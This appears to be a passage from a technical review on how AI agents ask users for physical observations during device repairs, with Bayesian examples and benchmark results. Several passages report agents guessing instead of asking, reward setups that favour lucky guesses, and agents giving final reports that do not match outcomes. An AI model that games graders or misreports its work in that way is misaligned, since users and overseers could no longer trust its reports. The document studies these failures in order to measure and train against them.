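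Exploring lowered LM-HOP's average score. It earned 3.0 points per run, compared with 4.7 for a version that never explored and 5.6 for a robot that knew the true figures from the start. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer LM-HOP because the version that never explored did very badly when it happened to start with the less available person.

The estimates took 1,000 to 2,000 runs to converge. Someone repairing one greenhouse might answer only ten questions, and the agent may never learn which answers were right. Even knowing that nine were right would be weak evidence of high accuracy, because a user who is right only 70% of the time would get at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time. It seems more practical to start with a rough accuracy for each kind of question, high for reading a printed number and lower for noticing a brief flash, and to adjust it only when the user makes a clear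 mistake.

Availability also depends on how the agent behaves. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, surveyed 50 people about helping a robot that can't press lift buttons. People's willingness to help depended on both how recently and how often the robot had already asked. The robot waited by the lift for a limited time, and if no one helped, it went to find someone in an office. An agent waiting for a report also needs a plan in case no reply comes, such as doing other work or leaving the device in a safe state.

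People also get tired or hand over to someone else, and LM-HOP adjusts slowly to this because each new reply counts for less as the runs add up. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) lets the adviser's reliability change over time. Its adviser recommends actions rather than reporting states, but the results are still relevant because they show that even poor advice can help an agent that discounts it. In a simulated chase, an agent that tracked a poor adviser's reliability scored −8.0, compared with −10.7 for an agent with no advice and −13.7 for one that always followed the poor adviser.

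In another test, the agents had to ask for advice, and the adviser's suggestions were random. An agent that assumed a fixed, moderate reliability asked about 20 times per chase. An agent that learned the adviser's reliability asked 0.33 times, while one that also allowed for the possibility that the adviser would improve asked almost 6 times. Which approach is better depends on how likely the adviser is to change.

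### A human observer for a drone

*HARPS* (Burks, Ray and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea of a person as a sensor with human participants. In the simulation, a drone searches for a target that moves along roads or on foot. A person watches several fixed cameras, draws areas on a map and labels them "farm" or "pond". The drone can then ask questions such as "Is the target south of the lake?" while it flies. It chooses its movements and questions together, with a small penalty for each question.

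The drone caught the target in 82% of 250 runs with a simulated observer who was 90% accurate and 90% available, compared with 63% without one. When Burks and colleagues varied the accuracy, an observer who was right half the time gave no significant help, since the answers were no better than chance. An observer who was right 30% of the time did help, because the drone could treat each answer as evidence for the opposite. Underestimating the observer's accuracy harmed the drone's performance slightly less than overestimating it.

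Thirty-six people then took part, each in all three of the human conditions below, with up to 15 minutes per search:

| What the person could do | Searches in which the drone caught the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing (drone alone, 40 runs) | 47.5% |
| Answer the drone's questions | 77.8% |
| Volunteer information | 88.9% |
| Both | 97.2% |

People helped more when they could volunteer information than when they could only answer questions, although the difference was only four searches out of 36. An agent repairing a device can get some of the same benefit by ending a request with "Tell me if you notice anything else".

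On average, people answered only 57% of the drone's questions, and some said the questions were hard to notice. Availability showed no clear link with performance. People with higher accuracy tended to catch the target sooner, but accuracy explained only about 11% of the variation.

One participant knowingly gave the drone a false report because it kept drifting towards a town with many roads and the participant wanted it to search elsewhere. A true report that the target was not in the town would have had the same effect. A greenhouse owner who is tired of checking fuses might say the fuse is fine without looking. The agent can make this less likely by accepting "I don't want to check that" as an answer, so the user doesn't have to invent an observation to change the plan.

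### Why asking again adds little

In the tiger problem, two listens that agreed gave much stronger evidence than one, because each listen had an independent chance of error. In Rosenthal and colleagues' model, asking the same person again produces no new observation, so an agent cannot overcome a user's mistakes by repeating the question.

The reason is in the mathematics of combining measurements. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the rule for m sensors as

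P(s | o₁, …, oₘ) ∝ P(s) · P(o₁ | s) · … · P(oₘ | s)

which holds only if the measurements are conditionally independent given the state. That means that once the true state is known, an error in one measurement makes an error in another no more likely.

Suppose a light is equally likely to be on or off, and each report is right 80% of the time. After one report of "on", the probability that the light is on is 80%. If two people look separately and both report "on", the probability rises to (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 94%. If one person looks once and reports "on" twice, it stays at 80%, because repeating the report doesn't correct a mistake such as looking at the wrong light. An agent that treated three reports from the same look as separate measurements would calculate about 98%, when the correct figure is still 80%.

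Real users fall somewhere between these cases. If there is a 25% chance that the user looks again, with a new and independent chance of error, and a 75% chance that they repeat their first answer, a second "on" raises the probability from 80% to about 83%. Asking again helps more when the agent has reason to expect a better look, for instance because the user has now shaded the light from the sun.

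Usually the agent can do better with a different observation. If the user says that the relay's light is on, the agent can check the temperature log for a rise. Suppose the temperature has a 90% chance of rising over ten minutes if the heater is running and a 10% chance if it isn't, perhaps because the sun came out. If the user's report made it 80% likely that the heater was running, a rise would make it 97% likely.

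Asking a second person also helps, provided they look before hearing the first answer. Both people can still make the same mistake if the agent's description leads them to the wrong light.

The agent can test whether the user is watching the right light by setting it on or off several times and asking for a report each time, without saying which state it chose. A user who is looking at a power light that never goes off will report "on" every time. If the reports match the agent's pattern, such as on, off, off, on, the user is almost certainly watching the right light.

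HARPS relies on the same independence assumption when it combines the person's answers with the drone's detections. The assumption is reasonable when the person is watching separate cameras, but less so when they are watching the drone's video feed. An agent would wrongly assume independence if it asked a user to confirm that the serial monitor shows "ON" and counted the reply as separate evidence from the log.

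### When the report and the log disagree

A log and a user's reply can both be accurate even when they seem to conflict. In the LED exercise, the log showed ON because it recorded the command, while the user correctly reported that the LED was dark.

Now suppose the greenhouse controller measures current in the heater's supply wire. The reading is high enough for the heater to be running, but the user says the heater's indicator light is off. The agent starts with even odds that the heater is on. The user reports the light correctly 95% of the time, and a reading this high occurs 98% of the time when the heater is on and 1% of the time when it is off. If the light always shows whether the heater is on, the probability that it is on is (0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 84%.

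The result of the calculation depends on which explanations it includes. The indicator light may have burnt out, in which case the user is right about the light and the heater is still on. Or the heater may have switched off between the reading and the report. The agent should first compare the times of the reading and the report, then request an observation that would distinguish between the remaining explanations. Until it has that observation, it should treat the heater as on, since wrongly assuming that the heater is off could hurt someone.

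*AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, sets a similar standard for conflicting evidence. The agent should tell the user that the sources disagree and take no action that depends on the disputed point. An agent that silently chooses one source fails the test.

Current models are unreliable at this. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KC-Bench*, gave nine models 238 tasks, each containing one hidden conflict. In some, the user stated something false about the world. In others, a customer's email address matched an account but their name did not, or an old contact record contradicted a newer one. To pass, the agent had to notice the conflict and avoid unsafe actions. Each of these three models had the highest score on one kind of conflict:

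| Model | False statement | Customer details don't match | Outdated record |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 68% | 38% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7% | 51% | 80% |

The nine models did not include the strongest ones of late 2026, and none of the tasks involved a device. The shop tasks also teach agents to trust records over the user. That is right when a customer's name doesn't match the account, but it could be harmful in a repair, where the user is a more reliable source than a log on the state of an LED.

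A model may also choose between sources for poor reasons. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven small open models a written summary and a series of readings that pointed to opposite predictions. One of the two was always right, and in some tests the prompt contained a clue to which, such as a later timestamp or a note that the other source was corrupted. The models followed timestamps more consistently than signs of unreliability. Qwen3 models favoured numbers, while Llama and Mistral models leaned more towards text. Nearly all the models did better when the correct source came last in the prompt.

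These models have at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. But the effect of order is a concern for any agent that talks with a user throughout a repair, because the newest message always comes last in the conversation. If the user glances at the board and contradicts an earlier, careful reading, the agent should not trust the glance over the reading just because it is more recent.

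### When a report goes out of date

A report can be right when the user makes it and wrong an hour later. The full POMDP update in Lauri and colleagues' survey allows for this by first predicting how the state may have changed:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum runs over the old states s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a changes state s into s′. Suppose a report leaves the agent 95% sure that the temperature sensor's cable is connected. The user then moves the board, which has a 10% chance of pulling the cable loose. The agent's belief should fall to 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, and to 69% after two more moves, even without a new report.

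To judge whether a report is still valid, the agent should consider what has happened since the user made it, not just how old it is. A relay's part number stays valid for years unless someone replaces the board, whereas a report of the vent's position is useless as soon as the motor runs. New firmware, for example, may change what the LED does without affecting which terminal the user connected.

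Sometimes the agent can update a report without asking again. If the user said the lamp was on while the pin was low, and the agent has since set the pin high, it should expect the lamp to be off. The old report no longer describes the lamp, but it is still good evidence about the relay's polarity.

### Keeping a record of observations

To apply any of this, the agent has to know what each report was based on, and a language model can lose track of that in a long conversation. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper on what they call Chat-Debugging, Ash and Hu (2026) analysed three chat logs from a fourth-year electrical engineering student who used GPT-4o to debug his projects. They also interviewed him.

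The log about software contained eleven prompts over half an hour, and the model's code usually fixed each error at the first attempt. The other two logs involved hardware. In one, the student spent an hour trying to get a microcontroller board to detect a chip. The model first assumed software was at fault and moved on to other causes when the serial port turned out to be invalid. The student gave up without finding the fault, because he had no spare cable or second computer to test with. In the other, he asked whether pin 15 was suitable for an LED, and the model took this as a question about where to connect the 5-volt supply. He corrected the model, and it updated the code.

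The student said that in long hardware conversations the model would "forget things or modify things that you had already told it". A short reminder usually corrected this. He also learned to describe the circuit in small pieces, because the model could assign several parts to the same pins if he described the whole circuit at once.

This example involves one student and a model from 2024, so it doesn't show how often newer agents make such mistakes. But an agent can't see when its picture of the circuit no longer matches the real one, and this student could correct the model only because he knew the circuit. Ash and Hu also cite earlier troubleshooting research that found that people who don't document their tests may repeat them or forget what the results meant.

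An agent can keep its record in a file outside the conversation and reread it before each new request. For the greenhouse, part of the file might look like this:

| Time | Observation | Source | Check again after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | Relay part number, copied exactly | user, reading the label | a new relay board |
| 10:20 | Relay light followed the signal for 30 seconds | user, watching | new firmware or a moved wire |
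| 10:40 | Temperature rose 4 °C in ten minutes with the pin low | sensor log | a change to the heater or sensor |
| 10:41 | The low voltage turns the heater on | nobody; the agent inferred it | a new relay board or rewiring |

Each entry should also give the firmware version and the user's exact words. "I think it was blinking" deserves less weight than "it blinked six times", and summarizing both as "LED blinks" loses that difference. For a similar reason, Burks and colleagues suggest letting people answer "probably" or "probably not".

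The last row is an inference, and the agent should label it as one. If the sun warmed the greenhouse during those ten minutes, the temperature reading is still correct, but the conclusion about the relay may be wrong. Without the label, the agent could mistake the conclusion for something the user saw when it reads the record in a later session.

### Confirming the result

The agent should ask the user to confirm the physical result before it reports that a repair has worked. Espressif's workshop requires this to finish the LED exercise. The user's confirmation matters because a greenhouse heater, unlike LoopHIL's radio links, leaves no recording that could show the agent's claim was unsupported.

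The confirmation has to come after the last change. If the user saw the heater working and the agent then tidied up the code, the user's report describes firmware that is no longer on the board.

The agent should also ask about more than one state of the heater. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.80 to a successful repair, 0.15 to a relay that is stuck on, and 0.05 to a dead heater circuit. If an accurate user reports that the heater is on, only the dead circuit is ruled out, and the probability of a successful repair rises to 0.80 / 0.95, or about 84%. To rule out the stuck relay, the agent also needs to know that the heater switches off.

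For the greenhouse, the agent can run this test with the lamp still plugged in where the heater will go. It sets the target temperature a few degrees above the current reading and asks whether the lamp is on, off or doing something else. Then it sets the target below the reading and asks again. Once the user connects the heater, the temperature log can provide separate evidence that it works.

If the user has checked the repair and doesn't reply, the silence is some evidence that it worked, since people tend to write back when something is broken. Suppose the repair has a 70% chance of having worked, and a user who has looked would stay silent 50% of the time after a success and 10% of the time after a failure. Silence from that user raises the probability of success to 92%. But if the user hasn't been to the greenhouse, the probability stays at 70%, and the agent usually can't tell whether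 the user has been there.

The agent should then leave the heater disconnected if it can, and report only what it knows: "The new firmware is installed and the temperature readings look normal. Nobody has seen the lamp switch on or off yet, so please don't connect the heater until we've tested that."

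## Measuring whether agents ask for the facts that matter

An agent can get a heater working without asking any useful questions, either by guessing the relay's polarity or by changing the firmware until the user says it works. This agent would get full marks on a test that checks only whether the heater works in the end. Five benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure how well agents get information from a person, and they deal with this problem in different ways. None of them uses a physical device, though one simulates a broken phone.

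### A phone that only the user can see

The simulated phone belongs to the telecom part of *τ²-Bench*. A customer has no service, has no mobile data or can't send picture messages. The agent can look up and change the customer's account, for example by enabling roaming, but it can't read the phone's settings. Only the customer, played by the language model GPT-4.1, has tools for the phone, so the agent has to ask whether airplane mode is on. Fifteen of the tools read the phone's state, such as the status bar, and fifteen change it, for instance by turning off airplane mode.

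A generator builds the tasks by combining small faults. It can produce 2,285 combinations, and the benchmark uses 114 of them, each with two to nine faults. At the end of each task, a program checks whether the problem on the simulated phone is gone.

In the first results, from 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks, o4-mini 42% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. GPT-4.1 had solved 74% of the benchmark's retail tasks, in which the customer can only talk. Both GPT-4.1 and o4-mini almost always failed tasks that needed more than seven actions.

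To measure how much harder the telecom tasks were when the agent had to work through a user, the researchers also ran them without one. The agent got a written summary of the problem and controlled every tool itself, including the ones on the phone. Having to guide a user lowered GPT-4.1's success rate by 18 percentage points and o4-mini's by 25. The faults and models were the same in both versions, so the difference measures the effect of working through a user. It doesn't show how much of the drop came from asking for observations and how much from getting the user to carry out the repair.

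In a third version, the agent received the correct sequence of steps in advance, including the user's, and only had to work through them with the user. Both models did better than in the ordinary version, so working out what to do was also part of the difficulty. The improvement was larger for o4-mini.

Newer models score much higher. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (OpenAI, 2025) reports 98.7% for GPT-5.2 on the telecom tasks, with a short, generally helpful instruction added to the prompt. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 99.25% for Claude Opus 4.6, averaged over five trials, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page lists 99.3%. With 114 tasks, the last two scores amount to less than one failure per run on average. The plain-language summary of *τ²-Bench* for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML still gives 34–49% as the success rate of the best current assistants, although that figure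 was long out of date by then.

### Plans that depend on what someone else knows

Agents do much worse on Ask2Decide, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues released in November 2026. The agent gets a short request and a set of records, and has to plan something such as delivery routes, a nurse roster or a recipe for a candy factory. An operator, who may be a person or a language model, has facts about the current day that the records don't show, such as a road closure that morning or a nurse's lapsed certificate. The 43 tasks contain 235 such facts.

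The operator sends at most 15 messages and answers only questions about a specific object. For example, the agent learns nothing by asking "Any other constraints?", but if it asks when vehicle 1 has to be back, the operator answers 10:00. If the operator rejects the agent's plan, the agent can revise it up to twice. But the agent knows its first plan will count, so it has a reason to ask before planning.

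Tang and colleagues score each hidden fact by its minimax regret, which a solver computes. The score is zero when one plan is best whether or not the fact holds, so a fact can be important to the business and still not be worth asking about. In the candy task, two ingredients now cost more than the records show. The best possible profit today is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if glucose syrup still had its recorded price, and $5,110 if maltose did. The best recipe is the same at either glucose price, so the glucose increase has a regret of zero. The maltose increase changes the best recipe and has a regret of 0.093.

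Many of the facts that matter have a *twin*, a fact of the same form about another object that leaves the best plan unchanged. In a ride-planning task, vehicle 1's early return changes the best plan, but a rule that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 does not. An agent that asks about everything should learn both kinds of fact at about the same rate, while one that considers how an answer would change its plan should learn more of the facts that matter.

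The table shows how four models did with a simulated operator. An unworkable plan is one that breaks a real constraint, such as a route that brings vehicle 1 back at 11:00. The last two columns count what each model had learned before its first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that were unworkable | Facts that mattered | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
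| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When Tang and colleagues gave the same models every fact at the start, only 5–28% of first plans were unworkable. Most failures therefore came from missing information rather than an inability to plan.

Three of the models learned the facts that mattered 39–52% of the time and learned the twins 32–41% of the time. The fourth asked almost no questions. Because the operator sometimes volunteered a fact, Tang and colleagues also counted only the facts that the agent asked about. The rates were then 36–39% and 27–31%, so the gap hardly changed. This small preference is uncertain, because each model attempted each task once and the 95% intervals for the two rates overlap for all three models.

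On the 17 largest tasks for which the solver could prove the best plan, the preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins, even though it asked 11.2 questions per task, more than on any of the smaller sets.

Some models would have struggled with the largest tasks even with perfect questions. Tang and colleagues measure the quality of a plan by its loss, which is 1 for an unworkable plan and otherwise

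loss = min(1, |value of the plan − value of the best plan| / |value of the best plan|)

On these tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an average loss of 0.59 when it had all the information. GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss was only 0.07 under the same condition, but it rose to 0.88 when the model had to ask.

Letting agents revise their plans hides most of the differences in asking. Over all 43 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini and DeepSeek had losses between 0.60 and 0.82 on their first plans, and between 0.42 and 0.45 after up to two revisions. GLM-5.3 Flash went from 0.98 to 0.62 while asking almost nothing, because an agent can learn from a rejection that its plan is wrong, and often which part. Tang and colleagues therefore treat the first plan as the test of asking and report the last one separately. This also makes sense for greenhouse heater firmware, because the first version may kill the seedlings.

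### Why one benchmark looks solved and the other doesn't

Weaker models probably don't explain the difference. GPT-6.1 Sol is a later model than GPT-5.2 from the same company, yet more than half of its first plans in Ask2Decide were unworkable.

A better explanation is that the telecom agent doesn't have to work out which facts matter, because its policy document often sets out, step by step, how to diagnose each kind of problem. If the customer has no mobile data, the agent can ask them to make each listed check. Ask2Decide has no such list, so the agent has to look at a plan with dozens of vehicles, nurses or flights and work out which unrecorded fact would spoil it.

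The scoring also differs. In the telecom tasks, only the phone's final state counts, so an agent loses nothing by asking unnecessary questions or trying a fix that doesn't help. If only the final plan counted in Ask2Decide, its eight easiest tasks would also look solved. On those tasks, the first plans of GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini and DeepSeek had average losses of 0.18, 0.53 and 0.40, but none of the three models' final plans averaged more than 0.01.

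The telecom tasks have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them or on similar ones. In the document that reports its 99.25% score, Anthropic warns that benchmark answers can end up in training data, but it doesn't say that this happened with these tasks.

A repair on a well-documented product is probably closer to the telecom tasks, since the manual lists the checks. A home-made greenhouse controller with no wiring diagram is closer to Ask2Decide in that nobody has written down which facts to ask about. But a relay board has only a handful of parts, so an agent can think through what each one would change and see that the polarity matters without solving a large scheduling problem. Ask2Decide is also harsher than a repair because it bans broad questions, while an agent helping with a repair can reasonably ask, "Does anything on the board look unusual?" So its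 percentages don't measure how often an agent would miss the polarity of a relay.

### Simulated users and real ones

Testing with people is slow, so most of these results depend on language models that play the user. To check how realistic these simulated users are, Tang and colleagues had 19 people act as the operator in 79 sessions, which covered 22 of the tasks and produced 321 replies. The planning agent was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They compared the people with two simulators. The default simulator is a language model with the facts and the answering rules in its prompt, and they calibrated the second on the human sessions.

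| | People | Default simulator | Calibrated simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plans that were workable | 91.5% | 93.9% | 92.4% |

When the agent proposed a wrong plan, people often said only that it was wrong or gave a hint. The default simulator nearly always supplied the missing fact, so the agent could fix its plan without asking any questions.

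This large difference in behaviour had little effect on the final plans, at least for this agent. The first plans differed more and, contrary to what one might expect, fewer were unworkable with people (about 33%) than with the default simulator (about 49%). This may be partly because people disclosed slightly more facts per reply (1.36 against 1.24). An overly helpful simulator can therefore make an agent look better at recovering from mistakes without making it look better at asking.

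The calibrated simulator picks its behaviour at random according to rates taken from the human sessions. It first decides, for example, whether to reject a plan with or without an explanation. One call to a language model then selects the facts to mention, and another writes the reply. Over 11 measures, its replies were about half as far from the human replies as the default simulator's were. Some of that agreement is built in, because the comparison includes replies from the nine of the 19 people who supplied the rates. Tang and colleagues' main conclusion doesn't depend on which simulator they used. When they swapped the simulators on 24 tasks, the number of unworkable first plans only changed from 14 to 16, compared with one or two when the agent had all the facts.

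Other studies have found similar differences between simulated and real users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customers of τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, with 451 people. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people and gave more complete information at the start. Tang and colleagues cite Zhou's study and three others as evidence that simulated users cooperate too readily and make agents look more successful than they are. One of those three, *Lost in Simulation* (2026), also found that tests with simulated users can give a wrong measure of how well agents serve speakers of some dialects.

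Simulated users also make mistakes. Two annotators read conversations from *τ²-Bench* and looked for turns in which the simulated customer broke its instructions, misused a tool or said something inconsistent. They found errors in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Errors that made the task impossible occurred in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively. *τ²-Bench* attributes the lower telecom rates to the simulated phone, because the customer reads the phone's state from a tool instead of tracking it from a written description.

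An agent can't score 99% if the customer spoils 6% of the conversations. The simulator may have improved since then, or stronger agents may give it fewer chances to go wrong. The telecom figure also comes from only 50 conversations, so it may have been bad luck.

For device work, the more serious gap is that the simulated customer's tools always return the true state, so the customer never looks at the wrong light or checks the screen a second too late. *τ²-Bench* does vary how easy the customer is to work with. In some tasks the customer is a patient 41-year-old office administrator, and in others a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and shares information only when asked. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. But the researchers say the benchmark doesn't explicitly model the difference in knowledge between an expert and a novice, which is a large part of most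 technical support.

Real users of a device will also leave out the correcting fact because they don't know it. Ask2Decide doesn't cover this case, since its operators had the fact written in front of them. Someone whose heater comes on at the wrong time can say so, but usually has no idea that the relay's polarity is the cause. A simulated user who replies "the relay is active-low" after a failed test gives the agent a diagnosis that few real users could supply.

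### How much is missing

An agent may know that it lacks information and still ask for too little. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang et al., August 2026) tests this with problems whose answers depend on a known number of missing facts, k. The greenhouse heater has k = 2 if the agent knows neither the relay's polarity nor which contact the user wired. The test set has 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge.

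In the logic problems, models almost always noticed that something was missing, judging only 0.6% of the incomplete problems to be complete. But when k was 2 or more, they got the number of missing facts right less than half the time. When k was 2, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

Choosing the facts was harder still. No model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of the problems with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts they needed helped only a little.

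Huang and colleagues also separate good questions from lucky answers. Besides checking the final answer, they record *final sufficiency*, which is whether the replies leave only one possible answer. An agent that asks about the relay and then guesses the contact will be right half the time, but it never has sufficient information. Such luck can be common. In an existing medical benchmark, a 30-billion-parameter model got roughly 60–70% of the cases right from the incomplete description it started with.

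For 12 of 14 models, a poor first question did little harm if the second asked for a needed fact. These models ended up with sufficient information almost as often as when the first question asked for one, with a difference of less than 5 percentage points. In problems with several missing facts, it mattered more whether the model kept asking. This is encouraging for a repair in which each check takes a few seconds, but less so when each one means a walk to the greenhouse. The study doesn't consider that difference because it treats all questions as requiring the same effort.

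In the medical problems, where one finding determines which examination makes sense next, models that asked for the right facts in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers. In games of Twenty Questions, some models were better than others at naming the target from the same finished conversation. A wrong answer can therefore come from failing to use the replies, even if the questions were good. Many of the models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are no longer current, so newer ones may do better.

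### Questions for later, and forced questions

Sometimes the best time to ask is before the agent needs the answer. While the user has the controller's cover open, for example, the agent could ask for the relay's part number in case it matters next month. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar skill with preferences. Its benchmark, ATRBench, gives each of 20 simulated users a set of standing preferences, such as avoiding crowded or loud events. The agent first helps the user with everyday tasks and may ask about preferences as it does so. Later it has to act while the user is offline, for instance by answering an invitation to a crowded event.

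Eight models got 15–24% of the later tasks right without special instructions, and 83–97% when Wu and colleagues told them the relevant preference. Each model's gap was between 62 and 77 percentage points, and prompting the models to ask closed at most 15.5% of it. In one version, the agent had to ask one question about preferences in every session. Seven of the eight models did so, but only 6–10% of their questions matched one of the user's hidden preferences.

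The size of this gap is partly due to how Wu and colleagues built the benchmark. They kept a later task only if an agent that knew the preference usually passed and one that didn't usually failed. The earlier tasks also give no direct sign of which preferences will matter, so even a sensible agent has to guess what to ask. An agent working with a board on the bench has more information, because it can see from its own code which facts the firmware depends on.

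*PersonaCUABench*, from October 2026, tests agents that use a web browser. Simulated users with 44 profiles rephrase 74 tasks, often leaving out requirements. The agent can ask them up to five questions. On average, nine models met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the rephrased ones.

The agents asked 609 questions, and only 24% of them concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Some of the others may still have been useful, since an agent can have good reason to confirm something before it spends the user's money. When Li, Cao and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the rephrased requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, and its score with the original instructions on tasks that involved an action, such as placing an order, fell from 58% to 47%. The simulated user had answered the unnecessary questions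 with constraints that weren't in the task.

Better questions would have fixed only some of the failures. Of the runs that scored below the original request, 17% lost points only on requirements that the user never mentioned. In 60%, the agent used what the user said but still got something wrong. In another 11%, the agent correctly stopped because the user had asked it to wait for a review or leave the last step to them, but the automatic checker counted this as a failure. A test of device questions could have the same flaw if agents lost points for leaving a heater disconnected until someone can look at it.

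### What a test of device questions should record

To test device questions, testers could wire real boards themselves so that they know each board's true state. For the relay and the contact, four boards would cover every combination. Each agent should attempt all four, as in Huang and colleagues' problems, where a model is tested on every possible answer to the same question and so can't do well by always guessing the most likely one.

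Suppose, as before, that a question takes 3 minutes and a wrong guess takes 60, and that the user's replies are right. Four different agents would get these results:

| What the agent does | Heater works first time | Heater works in the end | Average minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 30 |
| Asks about the relay and guesses the contact | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 33 |
| Asks about the relay and the contact | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 6 |
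| Asks about both and eight other things | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 30 |

If the testers recorded only whether the heater works in the end, all four agents would look the same. Recording whether the first attempt worked would show which two guessed, but the agent that asked ten questions would still look as good as the one that asked two. Users of the ten-question agent lose as much time as users of the agent that asked nothing, so the testers also need to count the minutes users spend, including any walking and waiting.

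Using equal numbers of each board makes a sensible assumption look reckless. If nearly everyone owns the same kind of relay, an agent may be right to assume the user has it when a mistake would be harmless. The testers should therefore also report an average weighted by how common each board is.

The test should include some unknown facts that the agent has no reason to ask the user about. One could be the status LED's polarity, since the firmware blinks the LED evenly and works either way. Another could be whether the board has a display, which the agent can find out itself over the I2C bus. The test can then record how often the agent asks each kind of unnecessary question. For facts that are meant to be hidden, the testers need to check that the agent's tools get the same readings from boards in different states.

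Two further runs would help show why an agent fails. In one, the agent gets every fact at the start, as in Ask2Decide. In the other, it has no user to ask but can read a camera or a current sensor, much like the telecom agent that controlled the phone itself. An agent that fails with all the facts has trouble writing firmware. If it succeeds with the facts but fails with the sensor, it probably isn't choosing the right observations. If it fails only when it has to ask a person, the likely causes are the wording of its questions, its use of the replies, or the replies themselves.

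To find where an exchange went wrong, an evaluator has to record the true state, the question, the user's reply and the agent's next action separately. Suppose the relay's light is off, but the user looks at the power light instead and replies that it is on. The agent's description of the light may be to blame. If the user correctly replies that the relay's light is off and the agent carries on as though it were on, a better-worded question wouldn't have helped.

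At least some of the users should be real people standing at real boards. Simulated users could cover the remaining runs, but they need to be able to misread the state, look at the wrong part or fail to reply, which the telecom customer can't do. The testers should take the rates for these mistakes from people using devices, then check the simulator against a different group of people. Any run in which the agent asks the user to do something dangerous should count as a failure, even if the heater ends up working.

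The test should also compare the agent's final message with what anyone has observed. LoopHIL caught unsupported claims by decoding its own recordings of the radio signal, and a current sensor that the agent can't read could be used to check claims about a heater. The user's satisfaction is a poor substitute. When the agent delivered its result, the simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* believed that 56% of the failed action tasks were done, but this fell to 27% once they saw what had changed on the website. In some of those tasks the agent had correctly stopped at the user's request, but in others its report didn't match the outcome. Asking the agent how it behaved is no better, because the models' self-descriptions in *AgentHabit* were far from what they did.

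## Training agents to ask

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by having it attempt tasks many times and making the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Whether the agent learns to ask about a relay or to guess depends on which of the two earned more. Suppose the reward is 1 if the greenhouse heater works when the grader checks it and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent's best guess about the relay's polarity is right 70% of the time. Its average reward depends on how the trainers built the task:

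| Training task | Act without asking | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions state the polarity | 1 | 1 |
| The polarity is missing and nobody can supply it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The polarity is missing, but the agent can retry until the heater works | 1 | 1 |
| The polarity is missing, a user knows it, and only the first attempt counts | 0.7 | 1 |

Asking earns more only in the last row. Many well-known coding benchmarks resemble the top row. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) points out that such benchmarks give complete instructions and grade only the result, so a lucky guess scores the same as asking the user.

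The questions in this table are free, so an agent would also have no reason to hold back. If each question has a price c, asking is better when

c < (success rate after asking) − (success rate without asking)

For the relay, this is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 if the user is always right, 0.25 if the user is right 95% of the time, and 0 if the user is right 70% of the time. The penalty for asking can reasonably be based on the user's time. If a failure wastes 60 minutes and loses 1 point of reward, a 3-minute question should lose 0.05 points and a 12-minute question 0.2.

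The mix of training tasks also affects whether an agent learns to ask. Suppose one task in ten leaves out the polarity, and the agent can't yet tell which. Never asking earns an average reward of 0.97 and always asking earns 1 − c, so any penalty c above 0.03 pushes the agent towards never asking. Asking only when the polarity is missing would earn more than either at any penalty below 0.3, but the agent may stop asking before it learns to recognize those tasks. Trainers can avoid this by including more tasks with missing facts, or by starting with a low penalty and raising it later.

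### Instructions and examples

The easiest method is to tell the agent to ask. As *AgentHabit* and ATRBench showed, this can greatly increase how often an agent asks without much improving its choice of questions.

Giving the agent a tool for asking isn't enough either. HiL-Bench has 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps in the information provided, most of which become apparent only after the agent starts work. With all the information, GPT-5.4 solved 86% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 17% when it had to ask for what was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 91% to 39%. GPT-5.4 asked about only 23% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Newer models have since replaced all three.

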